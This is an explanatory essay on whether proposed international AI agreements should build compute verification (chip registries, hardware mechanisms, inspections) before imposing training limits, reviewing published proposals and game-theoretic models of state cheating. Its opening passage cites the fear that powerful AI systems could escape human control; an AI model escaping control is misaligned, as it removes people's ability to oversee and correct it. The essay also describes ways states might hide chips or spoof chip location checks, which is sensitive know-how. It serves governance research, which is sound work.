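# Building verification before setting limits in proposed international AI agreements

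## What would be built first, what would be limited later, and why the order matters

Researchers and campaigners have proposed international agreements that would bind states to common rules on how they develop or use artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the proposals would restrict the training of the most powerful systems. Their supporters fear that such systems could help people build weapons of mass destruction or could escape human control, and they doubt that one state acting alone can deal with those dangers. Rival states are unlikely to trust each other to comply, so the proposals also provide for verification, in which the parties, or a body acting for all of them, check whether each state is following the rules.

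Verification capacity consists of the tools, trained people, data and access rights needed to check compliance with an agreement. Much of it does not exist yet, so drafters can choose when limits begin. They can have states build and test the monitoring before any limit applies ("verification first"), or apply a limit at once and have states improve the monitoring afterwards ("limits first").

### Why agreements aim at chips

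An AI developer needs algorithms, data and computing power (compute). Algorithms and data are hard to police because a copy fits on a small storage device. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a survey by Harack, Trager and colleagues led from the University of Oxford, concentrates on compute because it is a physical asset that fills buildings, which states can check more easily than algorithms or data. Electricity is physical too, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that it has so many other uses that tracking it would intrude on far more of the economy.

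The scale of AI development also helps inspectors by giving them a place to start counting chips. Baker and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation RAND, describe large-scale AI development as using thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they put the leading projects of early 2025 closer to hundreds of thousands. Fewer than twenty factories make the most advanced chips, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt.

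Two units recur in the debate. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and analysts give the size of a training run as its total number of FLOP. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, so a newer chip that does the work of two H100s counts as two. A simple product connects the number of chips to the size of the run:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second at full speed × share of full speed achieved × seconds of running time

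If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, 5,000 of them would need about 58 days to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 10,000 would need about 29 days.

Developers train a model by using chips to process huge quantities of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or perform tasks. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the 2024 study, most chips that run AI models can also train them, so an inspector can't confirm an owner's claim to be doing only inference by looking at the chips. Large training runs are physically distinctive because the chips must exchange data with each other at very high speed. Inspectors could look for that traffic, or an agreement could restrict the connections between groups of chips.

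Compute is only a rough stand-in for danger. Scher and Thiergart use a cap on the size of training runs as their example partly because it is easy to state. They expect better algorithms to make dangerous training possible with fewer chips, and some of the danger to come from further training of existing models or from inference.

### Three kinds of monitoring, and what states can see unaided

A chip registry records who owns each AI chip and where it is. Owners report their chips to a central regulator and update the entry whenever they sell or move a chip. New chips are easier to track because inspectors could follow them from the factory. But millions of AI chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. The registry therefore depends on a baseline declaration, in which each party first states what chips it holds. A party that leaves chips out of it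 begins the agreement with hidden capacity.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in a chip, or devices attached to it, that report or restrict its location or use. They are mainly useful for showing what the chips are doing. In one design, a small secure processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case and records samples of the chip's memory, which a verifier compares with the work the owner declared. Tampering with the case would destroy the chip. A simpler design checks only location. The chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply shows roughly how far away it is. This method identifies the chip by a secret digital key, and anyone who extracts the key can make a different machine answer in its place.

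Data-center inspectors count the chips on site, compare a random sample with the registry, and install cameras to detect later removals or additions. They can also order recomputation, in which a data center that both sides trust re-runs a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Inspections test whether the declarations are accurate and can reveal undeclared chips inside a known site, but they cannot reveal a site that inspectors haven't been told about.

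For undeclared sites, a state has to rely on its own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, known as national technical means, which need no help from the other side. Satellites can detect the construction of data centers and power lines, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that images would distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones. Human sources and intercepted communications may do better. Harack and colleagues expect such methods to show in broad terms what a rival is doing and to make an incomplete declaration risky, but not to give reliable, continuing access to the details of what a rival's chips compute.

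The hardest part of verification is proving that something does not exist. Harack and colleagues suggest a partial solution. Because the number of chips is finite, the more of them inspectors can account for, the smaller any secret project must be. How small it needs to be depends on the rule. Suppose a state owns a million chips of the kind described above and inspectors account for 99% of them. In theory, the full million could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven hours, and the missing 10,000 would take 100 times as long. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should aim to slow a prohibited run by more than that factor, but a run slowed 100-fold would still take only 29 days. This is a worst case, since the missing chips might be broken or scattered among many owners, but a state deciding whether to stop its own work has to consider worst cases.

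A partly built verification system may also give much less protection than the share of tools in place suggests, because a cheater will look for the check least likely to catch a violation. Baker and colleagues observe that the whole system is therefore about as good as its weakest part. Extra checks help where they cover the same route to cheating. Harack and colleagues give the example of two independent checks that a cheater could beat 20% and 5% of the time; the chance of beating both is 1%. But excellent monitors on every declared chip add little if the other side can keep an undeclared data center.

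### The limit, and the promise to keep it

A binding limit is an obligation that caps or forbids an activity, such as a rule that no party may train a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This number is illustrative, and published drafts set their own compute thresholds. A duty to register chips or report large training runs is not a binding limit, because a party can do both and still train whatever it likes.

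Suppose two states, A and B, agree to stop large training runs. A stops. B says that it has stopped, but moves 5,000 chips to a site that A does not know about. Two months later, B has a model of a kind that the agreement forbids. If A discovers this quickly, it can restart its own program and will have lost some weeks. If A discovers it after a year, B may have gained a military or economic advantage that A cannot easily recover. A's window of vulnerability is the period in which A keeps the limit and would be harmed if B did not. Better monitoring and the ability to restart quickly both shorten this window.

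B may sign in good faith, sincerely preferring a world in which both states stop. But once A has stopped, B stands to gain more from carrying on, and it cannot prove today that it will resist the temptation next year. A can foresee this and refuse the deal, so both states keep racing even though both would rather have stopped. Theorists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one party cannot credibly promise to keep it later. Baker and colleagues add that A may gain very little safety from stopping alone. If the danger is a system that escapes control or helps terrorists, B's system can harm A too, and A will have weakened its own industry. Companies under a shared safety rule face a smaller version of this problem, since a rival could secretly break the rule to get ahead. Harack (2026) makes this point in *AI Verification* when arguing for robust evidence of compliance.

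How much verification a state demands depends on how much it thinks a secret violation would harm it. According to Harack and colleagues, states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after spending decades working out how to verify it. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought covert violations were unlikely to seriously threaten them. A government that regards advanced AI as decisive for its security will want verification much closer to that of the chemical treaty, and may have to wait for it to be developed.

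### Three possible orders

Setting limits before verification is ready opens a window of vulnerability on the day the agreement takes effect. One party may comply while the other secretly continues the restricted work, and monitoring would still be too weak to detect the violation. Even if both comply, each may suspect the other, and a false alarm could then cause the agreement to collapse.

Building verification first means states don't have to accept limits until they can detect cheating, but it also delays the limits. The race continues during the monitoring period, which runs from the start of monitoring to the start of the limits, and one side may use that time to stall, hide chips or extend its lead. It could stall by endlessly objecting to inspection procedures. Hiding chips is easiest before the baseline declaration, when nobody has a trustworthy count to compare with. The leader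 in AI capability may train as fast as it can so that the eventual limit freezes a larger gap, while the laggard may want more time if it is catching up.

Building verification first also leaves the commitment problem in place. If states promise to accept limits in three years, the balance of power may shift before they have to keep that promise. Harack and colleagues observe that arms control deals and civil war settlements have often succeeded or failed because of how they were phased in, since each side fears a sharp shift of power against it. They suggest some ways to implement a deal gradually, such as temporary exemptions for a few sensitive sites, but they do not claim to know how to design phases that would reassure everyone. States could also prepare without promising any later limits. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, supports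 some preparatory policy now and treats deliberately slowing AI development as a later step, if it becomes necessary.

States could also start crude monitoring and crude limits together, then refine both. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, another blog post, proposes that the United States and China cap the gigawatts of data centers that each may add. Such a cap would not require anyone to know what a particular chip is computing, but it would leave existing data centers free to train whatever they can. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* relies on inspectors with wide access, who would work beside the staff of laboratories and data centers, question them, and examine the equipment by hand. The article claims that an unapproved training run would then be extremely difficult to conduct unnoticed.

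Scher and Thiergart partly agree, since they think greater access can often make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues seem to disagree, judging that states could not verify rules on data-center computation if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. Much of the difference comes from the kind of verification each has in mind. Harack and colleagues want a system that can check detailed rules even on very sensitive work without exposing secrets, and inspectors with unrestricted access would not provide that protection. Starting with crude verification therefore depends on whether governments would let inspectors into the rooms where their most valuable models run. If they would, the case for waiting for better tools is much weaker.

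No single kind of evidence can settle which order is safer. The texts of the proposals show which order their drafters prefer and what event would bring the limits into force, but they are poor evidence of how a state would behave under them. Game theory can identify the conditions in which each order fails, but applying it requires realistic estimates of the odds of detection and the gains from cheating. The record of nuclear arms control shows how actual rivals have behaved, though chips, unlike warheads, are commercial goods in daily use. Engineering estimates can indicate how long the monitoring period would probably last, and pilot tests would give better evidence. Chip counts and efficiency trends help to estimate the risk of each additional month, because they show how much hidden capacity could accumulate and how much more a given chip could do by the end. What governments and companies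 have already done is the best guide to whether anyone would use that time to build the verification tools.

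## What the published proposals say should come first

The published plans differ most over what AI developers should do until verification tools are available. In the plans that put verification first, developers keep training new models until somebody decides to impose limits. In the most detailed plan that puts limits first, owners must switch off any chips that inspectors can't check. The plans were written by company employees, researchers and campaigners, and range from a short open letter to a full draft treaty.

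### Building the option to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast AI advances, and automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces better ones. By the next day, the letter had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

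The signers argued that companies may soon automate AI research, that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress, and that society may therefore "need the option to buy time" (quoted on Reece's blog, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), they also believe the world lacks the tools to slow progress across all the leading developers at once.

Building the option to slow down AI development does not commit anyone to using it. Someone who wants to stop next year and someone who expects never to need to can both support building it, which may help explain why employees of rival companies signed the same letter. Fortune called the letter's language careful and slightly vague.

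The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has tried to turn the request into a policy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for evaluating advanced AI, would consult companies and outside experts, then write guidelines identifying the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and setting a threshold for each. If a company's work crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move researchers and chips to other work, such as safety research, defences against AI-enabled attacks, or spreading existing AI. IFP expects that AI could still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today.

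This if-then design specifies the trigger much more firmly than the response. Crossing a threshold "would trigger consideration of efforts" to move resources, so political leaders could consider the matter and do nothing. IFP also does not recommend that the government or the companies commit to any particular guidelines. It sees the main benefit as planning, since officials and companies would have worked out a response before they needed one. That is a fair reason to have a contingency plan, but a foreign government could not treat the plan as a promise of restraint.

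IFP argues for building verification first partly because waiting to set a limit would allow a narrower one and provide more protection against cheating. It says a reliable international agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. With better tools, governments could restrict a few dangerous activities and leave the rest alone. A narrower limit would also be easier for governments and companies to accept.

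Alongside research on verification, IFP recommends tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection of American models against copying and theft, and faster construction of power plants and data centers. It does not ask American companies to hold back in the meantime. It estimates that the American lead over China is about eight months and thinks such policies could, in the best case, extend it to more than two years. IFP argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and a stronger negotiating position.

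China might draw a different conclusion. IFP also wants the two governments to discuss which verification tools they would use, so American officials would be asking China to help prepare for limits while trying to put it further behind. IFP's tests for a good policy include not systematically disadvantaging more cautious countries, but none covers whether the country that is behind would have a reason to stay in the process.

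Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a plan, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September 2026. The news agency ANI described the plan's three steps that month in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would then cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

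A company can take that first step alone because it restricts nothing. Embedded evaluators could find out how fast a company is moving. They could later check whether it was keeping an agreed pace, but there is no agreed pace until the industry completes the second step. Because they would be working in companies that had invited them, they could not help find a data center hidden by a foreign rival.

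In a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the leading laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing AI development. They wanted the companies to keep cooperating until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race to build more capable systems. An arrangement confined to American companies might not need new verification tools, since IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce domestic rules. But IFP also warns that such rules may disadvantage those companies against Chinese competitors.

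### A staged route to a treaty

The fullest account of how states might move from monitoring to limits is in an appendix to a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task until developers can proceed safely, which might take decades. The main text would impose limits as soon as the treaty entered into force, but Appendix C describes a more gradual, six-stage route to the same treaty.

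In stage one, the American and Chinese heads of state issue a joint declaration. They rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both governments begin tracking chips and AI research, declare a limited amount of what they find, and start research on verification methods.

Stage two adds secure communication channels between senior officials and a confidential annual exchange of information. Each government tells the other about its most consequential AI systems, including their purpose and hardware, and about the location and capacity of its data centers. Model weights and algorithms stay secret. The two governments also notify each other before any training run above an agreed size begins. Other countries start disclosing their data centers voluntarily.

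The two governments are still negotiating limits in stage three, although its title includes the word "limits". They discuss a ban on large training runs, the movement of chips into monitored facilities, and restrictions on research. They also test ways to check how chips are being used, so they can confirm compliance later. The limits take effect in stage four. In stage five, the world uses the time to work on making superintelligence safe, and in stage six it puts the solutions into practice.

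Three stages pass before any party has to reduce its AI training. Until then, the parties have made promises about how they will use AI and agreed to give notice of large training runs. A government could announce a run ten times larger than its last one and carry it out on schedule without violating the agreement.

Scher and colleagues say their sequence is a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. They do not say how long any stage should last or what would show that the parties were ready for the next. Elsewhere in the report, they write that states could take more substantial steps as political will increases. If progress depends on political will, a government can hold the process at stage two by losing interest.

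The proposal's early stages are also in some tension with its argument for a strict chip search. It rejects a system in which owners volunteer their chips for monitoring, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some. The disclosures in stages one and two seem open to the same suspicion. Intelligence agencies could still compare them with satellite images and sales records, but neither side would have much reason to accept the other's list as a baseline.

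### A treaty that limits training at once

Under the main text of the MIRI draft, the size of a training run determines its treatment:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The ceiling for further training of an existing model is 10²³ FLOP. A treaty body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

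These limits are low. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the 10²⁴ ceiling, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had used about three times that amount. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows what size of training run would be dangerous and because they wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms. They describe this and the other numbers in the draft as best guesses.

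A developer planning a training run in the middle band would have to let reviewers examine its code and training data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Other articles would ban research that makes training easier to hide or that brings superintelligence closer, including work on better algorithms. Inspectors would check compliance with the research ban by interviewing scientists and placing auditors in high-risk organisations.

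Owners would have to keep any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. That many chips would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling. Inspectors would begin with fairly crude methods, including cameras, power measurements, and their own presence on site. They could also require slower cables between chips to prevent large training runs. The Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's staff organisation, would lead the development of better tools while the limits were already in force.

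If the technical body decided that its current methods could not give enough assurance about some chips, the owner would have to power them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Factories would have to stop making AI chips wherever the body could not track the output.

Under this rule, a government that stalled over inspection procedures would leave its own data centers idle, instead of postponing the limits while it went on training models. A government that wanted to keep selling AI services would therefore have a strong reason to make the inspections work. This seems to be the best answer to stalling in any of the proposals.

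IFP and the MIRI researchers both expect an agreement without mature verification tools to involve intrusive inspections and idle chips. IFP treats that as a reason to build the tools first. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would rather accept both, because they think that continuing to race towards superintelligence carries an unacceptable risk of human extinction. A reader who puts that risk much lower will probably find IFP's order more attractive, whatever they think about cheating.

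Scher and colleagues give three further reasons for not waiting. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a plan to stop at the last safe moment may miss it. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors will have to police how people use it as well as what they train, which is harder to verify. The number of chips will also keep growing, and governments that come to see AI as decisive may start building secret facilities.

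The two approaches also favour different countries. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, whereas IFP wants to use the preparatory period to extend that lead. The United States therefore has a reason to prefer IFP's order and China a reason to prefer MIRI's, even if both governments were equally worried about AI.

#### Who could order an inspection

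An Executive Council would govern the treaty. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. Both would also have to agree to challenge inspections, which are visits at 24 hours' notice to a site where someone suspects a violation. As the draft stands, either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Each member could also veto decisions of the technical body. Read literally, that would include an order to power off its own chips, so the rule that penalizes stalling would apply to a stalling government only if that government consented.

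Both governments would have other ways to find out what was happening. Each would run its own verification effort and receive everything the technical body learned, and states would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If one government had credible evidence of a serious violation, it could try sanctions and then take what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. It would not need the council's permission, although the council would review the action afterwards. Military force is a poor substitute for a blocked inspection when both governments have nuclear weapons.

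The veto also affects how the limits can change. The head of the technical body could lower a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. If a new training method made smaller runs dangerous, either government could restore the old threshold after thirty days by withholding approval.

#### Finding the chips after the treaty begins

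Appendix D sets out when states would register their chip clusters:

| Time since entry into force | Clusters that states should have registered |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Day 10 | More than 1,000 |
| Day 100 | More than 100 |
| Year 2 | More than 16 |

The schedule starts with the largest clusters because they are the fastest to train on and the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that a small number of facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips, so monitoring would cover most of the world's capacity early, even though it would not yet cover most clusters.

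The draft contradicts itself about when smaller clusters must be registered. Article V gives states 120 days to register everything above 16 H100-equivalents, while the appendix allows two years. A cluster of 100 H100s could complete a training run of the prohibited size in about 117 days, so its owner could finish several before the appendix's deadline, although Article V would have made the cluster itself illegal long before then.

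The early dates also look optimistic if states have to verify each other's compliance. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues expect a site with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about one with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The day 10 deadline thus relies heavily on owners reporting honestly and on governments searching their own territory in good faith. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that registering clusters in phases may give states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centers.

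Even this limits-first treaty would need a monitoring period, because states could not register every large cluster on the first day unless they had already been looking for them. Under the appendix, governments would track clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty enters into force, while they prepare secure facilities and train staff. Much of the preparation would happen before the treaty exists, when no party has a legal duty to take part, and the draft gives no timetable for it.

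### Treaties with conditional limits

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. A developer whose model used more than a set amount of training compute would have to undergo audits of the model, its information security and how the organisation was run. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced AI, would oversee the process and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

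As in IFP's plan, the limit would depend on what the monitoring finds. But the audits would be compulsory, and institutes that received a bad result would have the authority to act on it. They could still hesitate, especially if the developer came from a powerful member state, but they would not have to wait for politicians to design a response.

Scholefield and colleagues also compare the thresholds in other proposals, which differ by up to a factor of 10,000. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would begin regulating at 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge at 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which places extra duties on its developer but does not ban the model.

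Several of these plans reserve larger training runs for a shared institution. Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would let nobody exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil propose a multinational consortium for work above 10²⁴. Rival states would then have a legitimate way to build powerful models together, though they would still have to make sure that nobody was building one elsewhere.

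States could enforce a high ceiling on training compute sooner than a low one. The MIRI draft matches its hardware threshold of 16 H100s to its ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the ceiling were 10²⁶, the equivalent threshold would be 1,600 H100s, and inspectors would have far fewer sites to find. States could therefore start with a high ceiling and crude monitoring, then lower the ceiling as inspections improved. But a ceiling of 10²⁶ would allow training runs more than thirty times as large as DeepSeek-V3's, so states might lower it too late.

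Conditional limits are also difficult to apply because it is hard to prove that a model is dangerous enough to stop. Scholefield and colleagues describe tests of AI capabilities as an immature science, in which small changes to the wording of a question can significantly alter the result. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot answer difficult biology questions probably cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them may still be unable to help an amateur succeed. Righetti suggests tests that would leave policymakers in little doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with the model's help.

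Such a trial would take time, and development would presumably continue while it ran. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide evidence that their models are safe, so that uncertainty would count against further development. IFP's guidelines and MIRI's rule about unverifiable chips also differ on whether work should continue when the evidence is inconclusive.

Scher and colleagues say two other proposals, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, share their own proposal's aim of preventing superintelligence before the world is ready for it. A plan with that aim could begin with either monitoring or limits.

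### What would start the limits

| Proposal | What comes first | Eventual limit | What would bring it in | Who decides | Restraint until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Tools for slowing development | Left open | Left open | Left open | None |
| IFP | Guidelines, verification research and a longer American lead | Resources move away from the riskiest automated research | A crossed threshold, followed by a political decision | US political leaders, with advice from CAISI | No new restraint on training |
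| Amodei | Outside evaluators inside companies | A coordinated pace | Agreement among companies, then governments | Companies, then governments | Scrutiny by evaluators |
| Scher and colleagues, staged route | Declarations, notice of large runs and tests of verification | Ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Growing political will | United States and China | Promises about the use of AI |
| Scher and colleagues, main text | The limit itself, with on-site inspection | Ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Entry into force | United States and China | None needed after entry into force |
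| Scholefield and colleagues | Compulsory audits above a compute threshold | A pause in development | A finding of unacceptable risk | Network of AI safety institutes | The audits |

The letter, IFP's plan and MIRI's staged route set no date by which limits must begin and name no event that would trigger them automatically. The closest thing to a deadline in IFP's report is a schedule for the tools, under which a new public-private consortium would decide when each verification technology needs to be ready and keep the research on track. Even if the consortium met every target, nobody would be obliged to use the tools to limit anything.

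A monitoring period on these terms could last indefinitely. IFP would not necessarily consider this a defect, since it chose measures it thinks are worthwhile even if the risks of automated research turn out to be small. But it is a defect if the risks are large and the parties can't agree that it is time to act. One of the open questions IFP lists is how long policymakers would have to decide if AI capabilities kept growing exponentially.

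IFP's thresholds also measure the danger from AI, while its research program is meant to make agreements verifiable, and there is no reason to expect the thresholds to be reached just when the verification tools are ready. If the thresholds were reached first, governments would have to negotiate without those tools. IFP anticipates this and wants intelligence agencies to develop their own ways of tracking foreign compute. Governments would then have to rely heavily on that tracking, and the resulting agreement would look much like the crude, intrusive one that the verification-first plan was supposed to avoid.

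Drafters could add a trigger for when the limits begin, but each kind has a weakness. With a fixed date, the limits might begin before anyone could verify them. If the limits began only when inspectors had accounted for a certain share of the chips, a government that opposed the limits could obstruct the count. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would depend on the unreliable tests that Scholefield and colleagues describe. A fixed date combined with MIRI's rule about unverifiable chips would at least discourage obstruction, provided that no government could veto applying the rule to itself.

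MIRI's main text has deadlines, but they all run from the day the treaty enters into force, and that date is unknown. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist. Their deadlines would stop governments that had already agreed to limits from delaying, but would do nothing to persuade reluctant governments to agree, which is the main purpose of the staged route.

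None of these documents can show whether a state would keep its promises, partly because their drafters did not need the consent of a rival government, a legislature or an AI industry with money at stake. The MIRI draft, for example, would require a party that wanted to leave to give twelve months' notice and then surrender its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. It is hard to imagine the United States or China dismantling its AI industry to leave a treaty it no longer trusted. Scher and colleagues themselves point to North Korea, which left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and continued its weapons program despite sanctions.

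## What game theory predicts about each order

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its predictions about AI agreements depend on how much each side expects to gain or lose, and theorists mostly have to invent those figures.

### Promises that a shift in power can break

War harms both sides, so two rational states should usually have a settlement available that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gave two main reasons why they sometimes fight anyway. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and may misrepresent it to get better terms. They also can't always commit to keeping a bargain.

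Monitoring helps with the first problem, because neither side can bluff much about how many chips it has if the other can count them. It helps less with the second, which concerns what a state will want to do later.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains how a shift in power can make a bargain impossible. The state that is strong today could use its strength to lock in good terms, so the weaker state must offer at least as much to dissuade it. The weaker state can hand over only so much at once, so it has to promise the rest. If power then shifts far enough and fast enough, the weaker state becomes strong enough to want to break that promise. The other state foresees this and uses its strength before the shift happens.

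For example, suppose two states are dividing benefits worth 100 a year for ten years. State A could act now and secure 60 a year, or 600 in total. If A waits, B will be stronger from next year on, and A will be able to bargain for only 30 a year. Even if B gives A everything in the first year, A can count on only 370 in total (100 plus nine years at 30). To match the 600, B would have to promise A another 230 in later years, when B would have no reason to keep that promise. If the shift were small, so that A could still claim 58 a year, the same offer would be worth 622 and A would accept it.

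A verification-first agreement similarly postpones the main concession, since the limits take effect only at the end of the monitoring period. By then, a leader that has pulled further ahead may decide it no longer needs the deal, and so may a laggard that has caught up and expects to take the lead.

Setting limits first avoids relying on a promise to accept them later, because each side gives something up on the first day. But if one side can cheat undetected, its hidden work shifts power in the way the limit was meant to prevent.

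The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two reasons to the years before one state builds superintelligence. It concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A monitoring period without limits would probably fall in those years, and a state that thought it was losing the race might attack before the period ended.

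### How likely detection has to be

The simplest inspection model asks whether cheating pays. Compared with complying, a state gains G if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses L if the other side catches it in time to respond. If the chance of timely detection is p, the expected gain from cheating is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is positive whenever p is below G/(G + L). A self-interested state cheats below that line and complies above it.

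If G is 10 and L is 15, the threshold is 10/25, or 0.4. When p is 0.3, cheating has an expected gain of 7 − 4.5 = 2.5, so a state under a limit has an incentive to cheat. When p is 0.8, cheating has an expected loss of 10, so the state does better to comply.

Suppose monitoring starts at p = 0.3 and improves by 0.1 a year. A limit that applied immediately would fail, because both states would have a reason to cheat and each would know this about the other. A limit could hold once p passes 0.4, just after the end of the first year. Waiting for p to reach 0.8 would take five years, and the race would continue during that time. States can therefore start limits before monitoring is complete, as long as it is already good enough to deter cheating.

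Some of the extra waiting might still be worthwhile, because neither government knows the other's G. If successful cheating were worth 20 instead of 10, the line would be at 0.57. If it were worth 60, the line would be at 0.8, and monitoring that comfortably deterred cheating worth 10 would only just deter cheating worth 60. A government that expects advanced AI to bring lasting dominance will take risks that would deter a government expecting a temporary commercial advantage.

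Drafters can reduce the monitoring an agreement needs by choosing a limit that is less rewarding to break. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an agreement holding a capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one holding it to zero, since a few hidden weapons would matter less. This is another argument for starting with a high ceiling on training compute, since a small secret data center would take too long to exceed it.

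Each state's chance of being caught must also exceed its own threshold for complying. If A has a 60% chance of catching B, but B has only a 35% chance of catching A, then on the first set of numbers B complies and A cheats. B can work this out beforehand, so A's good intelligence services do nothing to make B sign. If one state is an open society with a free press, its rival may already see clearly what it is doing, and most of the new monitoring may have to be of the rival.

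Crude monitoring can also produce false accusations against states that comply, which weakens their reason to do so. If a complying state has a 20% chance of being falsely accused and suffers the same loss of 15, it loses 3 on average, and the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 0.4 to 0.52. Limits that start early therefore need tools that rarely raise false alarms, or a procedure for resolving them before anyone retaliates.

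### A pause that becomes harder to keep

A model with one fixed value of p leaves out time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a preprint by an economist at Texas A&M University, includes it. In it, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI while continuing safety research. If the follower secretly breaks the pause, the leader has to find out and restart its own program before the follower catches up. The response window is the time the leader has to do this.

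Gan gives each country the same set of values: 3.2 for breaking the pause without an answer from the other side, 2.5 for a pause that both keep, 1.0 for an open race, and 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances. In the inspection example's terms, G is 0.7 and L is 1.5, so the line is at about a 32% chance of detection. Fairly weak monitoring would therefore deter a calculating state. But a state that broke the pause anyway would have a 68% chance of success at that level of monitoring, and a government worried about that outcome would want a much higher chance of detection.

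The window for detecting a violation also shrinks as the pause goes on. The pause stops capabilities research but lets the supply of chips grow, and Gan assumes that each side's compute doubles every six months. A secret program that starts later therefore runs faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the pause on the first day, 8.6 months if it waited a year, and 5.7 months if it waited two. The same quality of inspection that gave a 32% chance of timely detection at the start would give only about a 17% chance after two years.

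The countries could pay for more inspections, but only up to the amount that they gain from the pause. In the main example, the cost of deterrence overtakes that gain after 18.9 months. Several changes move the date:

| Change to the main example | How long both countries would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It could not begin |
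| The response takes two months to organise | 10.9 months |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
| Both sides verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 months |

These results give some support to each order. Verification research that halved the cost of monitoring could turn an impossible pause into one that lasts a year and a half, which is a good reason to build tools first. But the window shrinks only because compute keeps growing. A limit that also stopped each side from adding chips would end that growth, and the sooner it did so, the less compute a cheater would have.

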